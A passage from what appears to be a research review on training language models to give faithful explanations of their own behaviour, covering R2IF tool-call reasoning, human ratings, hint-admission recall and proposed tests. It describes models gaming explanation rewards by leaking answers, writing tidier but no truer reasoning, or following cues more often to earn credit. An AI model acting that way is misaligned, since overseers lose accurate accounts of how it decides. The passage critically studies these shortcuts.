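A language model wrote the reference accounts. The third score does little to reward reasoning. The researchers compute it only for calls that already match the correct one, and these calls include their required parameters, so they get that third of the score however poor the reasoning is.

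On one benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 38% to 72%, though rewarding correct calls alone had already raised it to 64%. Eight evaluators then rated the reasoning on five tasks each, using Bhambri and colleagues' four headings:

| Average rating (1–5) | Before training | Correct calls rewarded | R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.83 | 2.45 | 4.85 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.15 | 2.73 | 4.83 |
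| Interpretability | 2.88 | 2.58 | 4.80 |
| Faithfulness | 2.78 | 2.28 | 4.78 |

The ratings fell when only correct calls earned a reward, much as the maths solutions became harder to check. R2IF's increase is too large to dismiss as noise, even with only 40 ratings per figure. But R2IF rewards a model for naming each format rule and each change, which makes the reasoning look thorough. The evaluators didn't have to predict a call, so their ratings are evidence only of how clear and plausible the reasoning seemed.

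The student model's results are less favorable. Reading R2IF's reasoning raised the student's success rate by 5 percentage points on the first benchmark but lowered it by 28 points on a second, ACEBench, where the untrained model's reasoning lowered it by 44. Even the 5-point gain is hard to interpret, because the student also supplied the reward during training and can copy the right values from reasoning that already contains them, which is the leakage problem described earlier.

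### Better scores without better self-description

Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants because of a complicated mix of income, job history and missed payments. Training it to be predictable might lead it to give the explanation "I reject anyone earning under £30,000" and to follow that rule exactly. Its explanations would then be true and apply to many new cases, but the model would be cruder, and the applicants it rejected before the training would still have no accurate explanation.

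The hint test has the same ambiguity. Suppose 100 questions each contain a hint that disagrees with the model's usual answer. The hint changes 30 answers, and the model admits this for 6 of them. In this invented example, three kinds of training all improve recall:

| | Answers the hint changes | Answers with an admission | Recall on new answers | Recall on original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
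| Before training | 30 | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| Model admits more | 30 | 27 | 90% | 90% |
| Model follows fewer hints | 6 | 6 | 100% | 20% |
| Model follows and admits every hint | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Only the model that admits to following hints more often describes the original behaviour better. Following fewer hints may be desirable, but it doesn't change the explanations. A model that follows and admits every hint has perfect recall on the original answers too, but 70 of its admissions are false for those answers.

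Hase and Potts give extra weight to reasoning that corrects a prediction the predictor would otherwise get wrong. Such corrections mostly occur when a cue has changed the answer, so the extra weight rewards a model for following the cue as well as for admitting that it did. They report that a weight above 5 can make models follow cues more often, and they chose 5 because it kept the rate roughly constant in large models. A constant rate is reassuring, but models could still have become more likely to follow cues on some questions and less likely on others.

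To tell these cases apart, researchers should save the original model's answers, with and without the cue, to questions kept out of training. After training, they can count how many answers changed and score the new explanations against both the old and the new answers, as Guo and colleagues did. A predictor given only the answers, like Hase and Potts's, shows whether the behaviour itself has become easier to predict.

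A chain of thought needs a further check because it comes before the answer and can influence it. After training, the sentence about adjusting to the user's perspective may help produce the "no" in the doughnut case. Resampling that sentence would show whether it does. If it does, the sentence is part of how the trained model decides, but it still may not describe how the original model decided.

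Other shortcuts need different tests. If a model raises its score by repeating its answer in its explanation, the gain should disappear on changed questions that have a different answer. If it has only learned to write tidier text, readers will give higher ratings but catch no more planted errors. For R2IF, researchers could change the required format from "City, State" to "City, Country" and check whether both the reasoning and the call change to match. They could also edit only the reasoning and check whether the call changes. Testing the reasoning on a different student model would show whether it helps models other than the one that supplied the reward.

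None of these training studies asked people to predict what the trained model would do next. Kirchner and colleagues' participants judged solutions, and R2IF's evaluators gave ratings. Language models made all the predictions in these studies.
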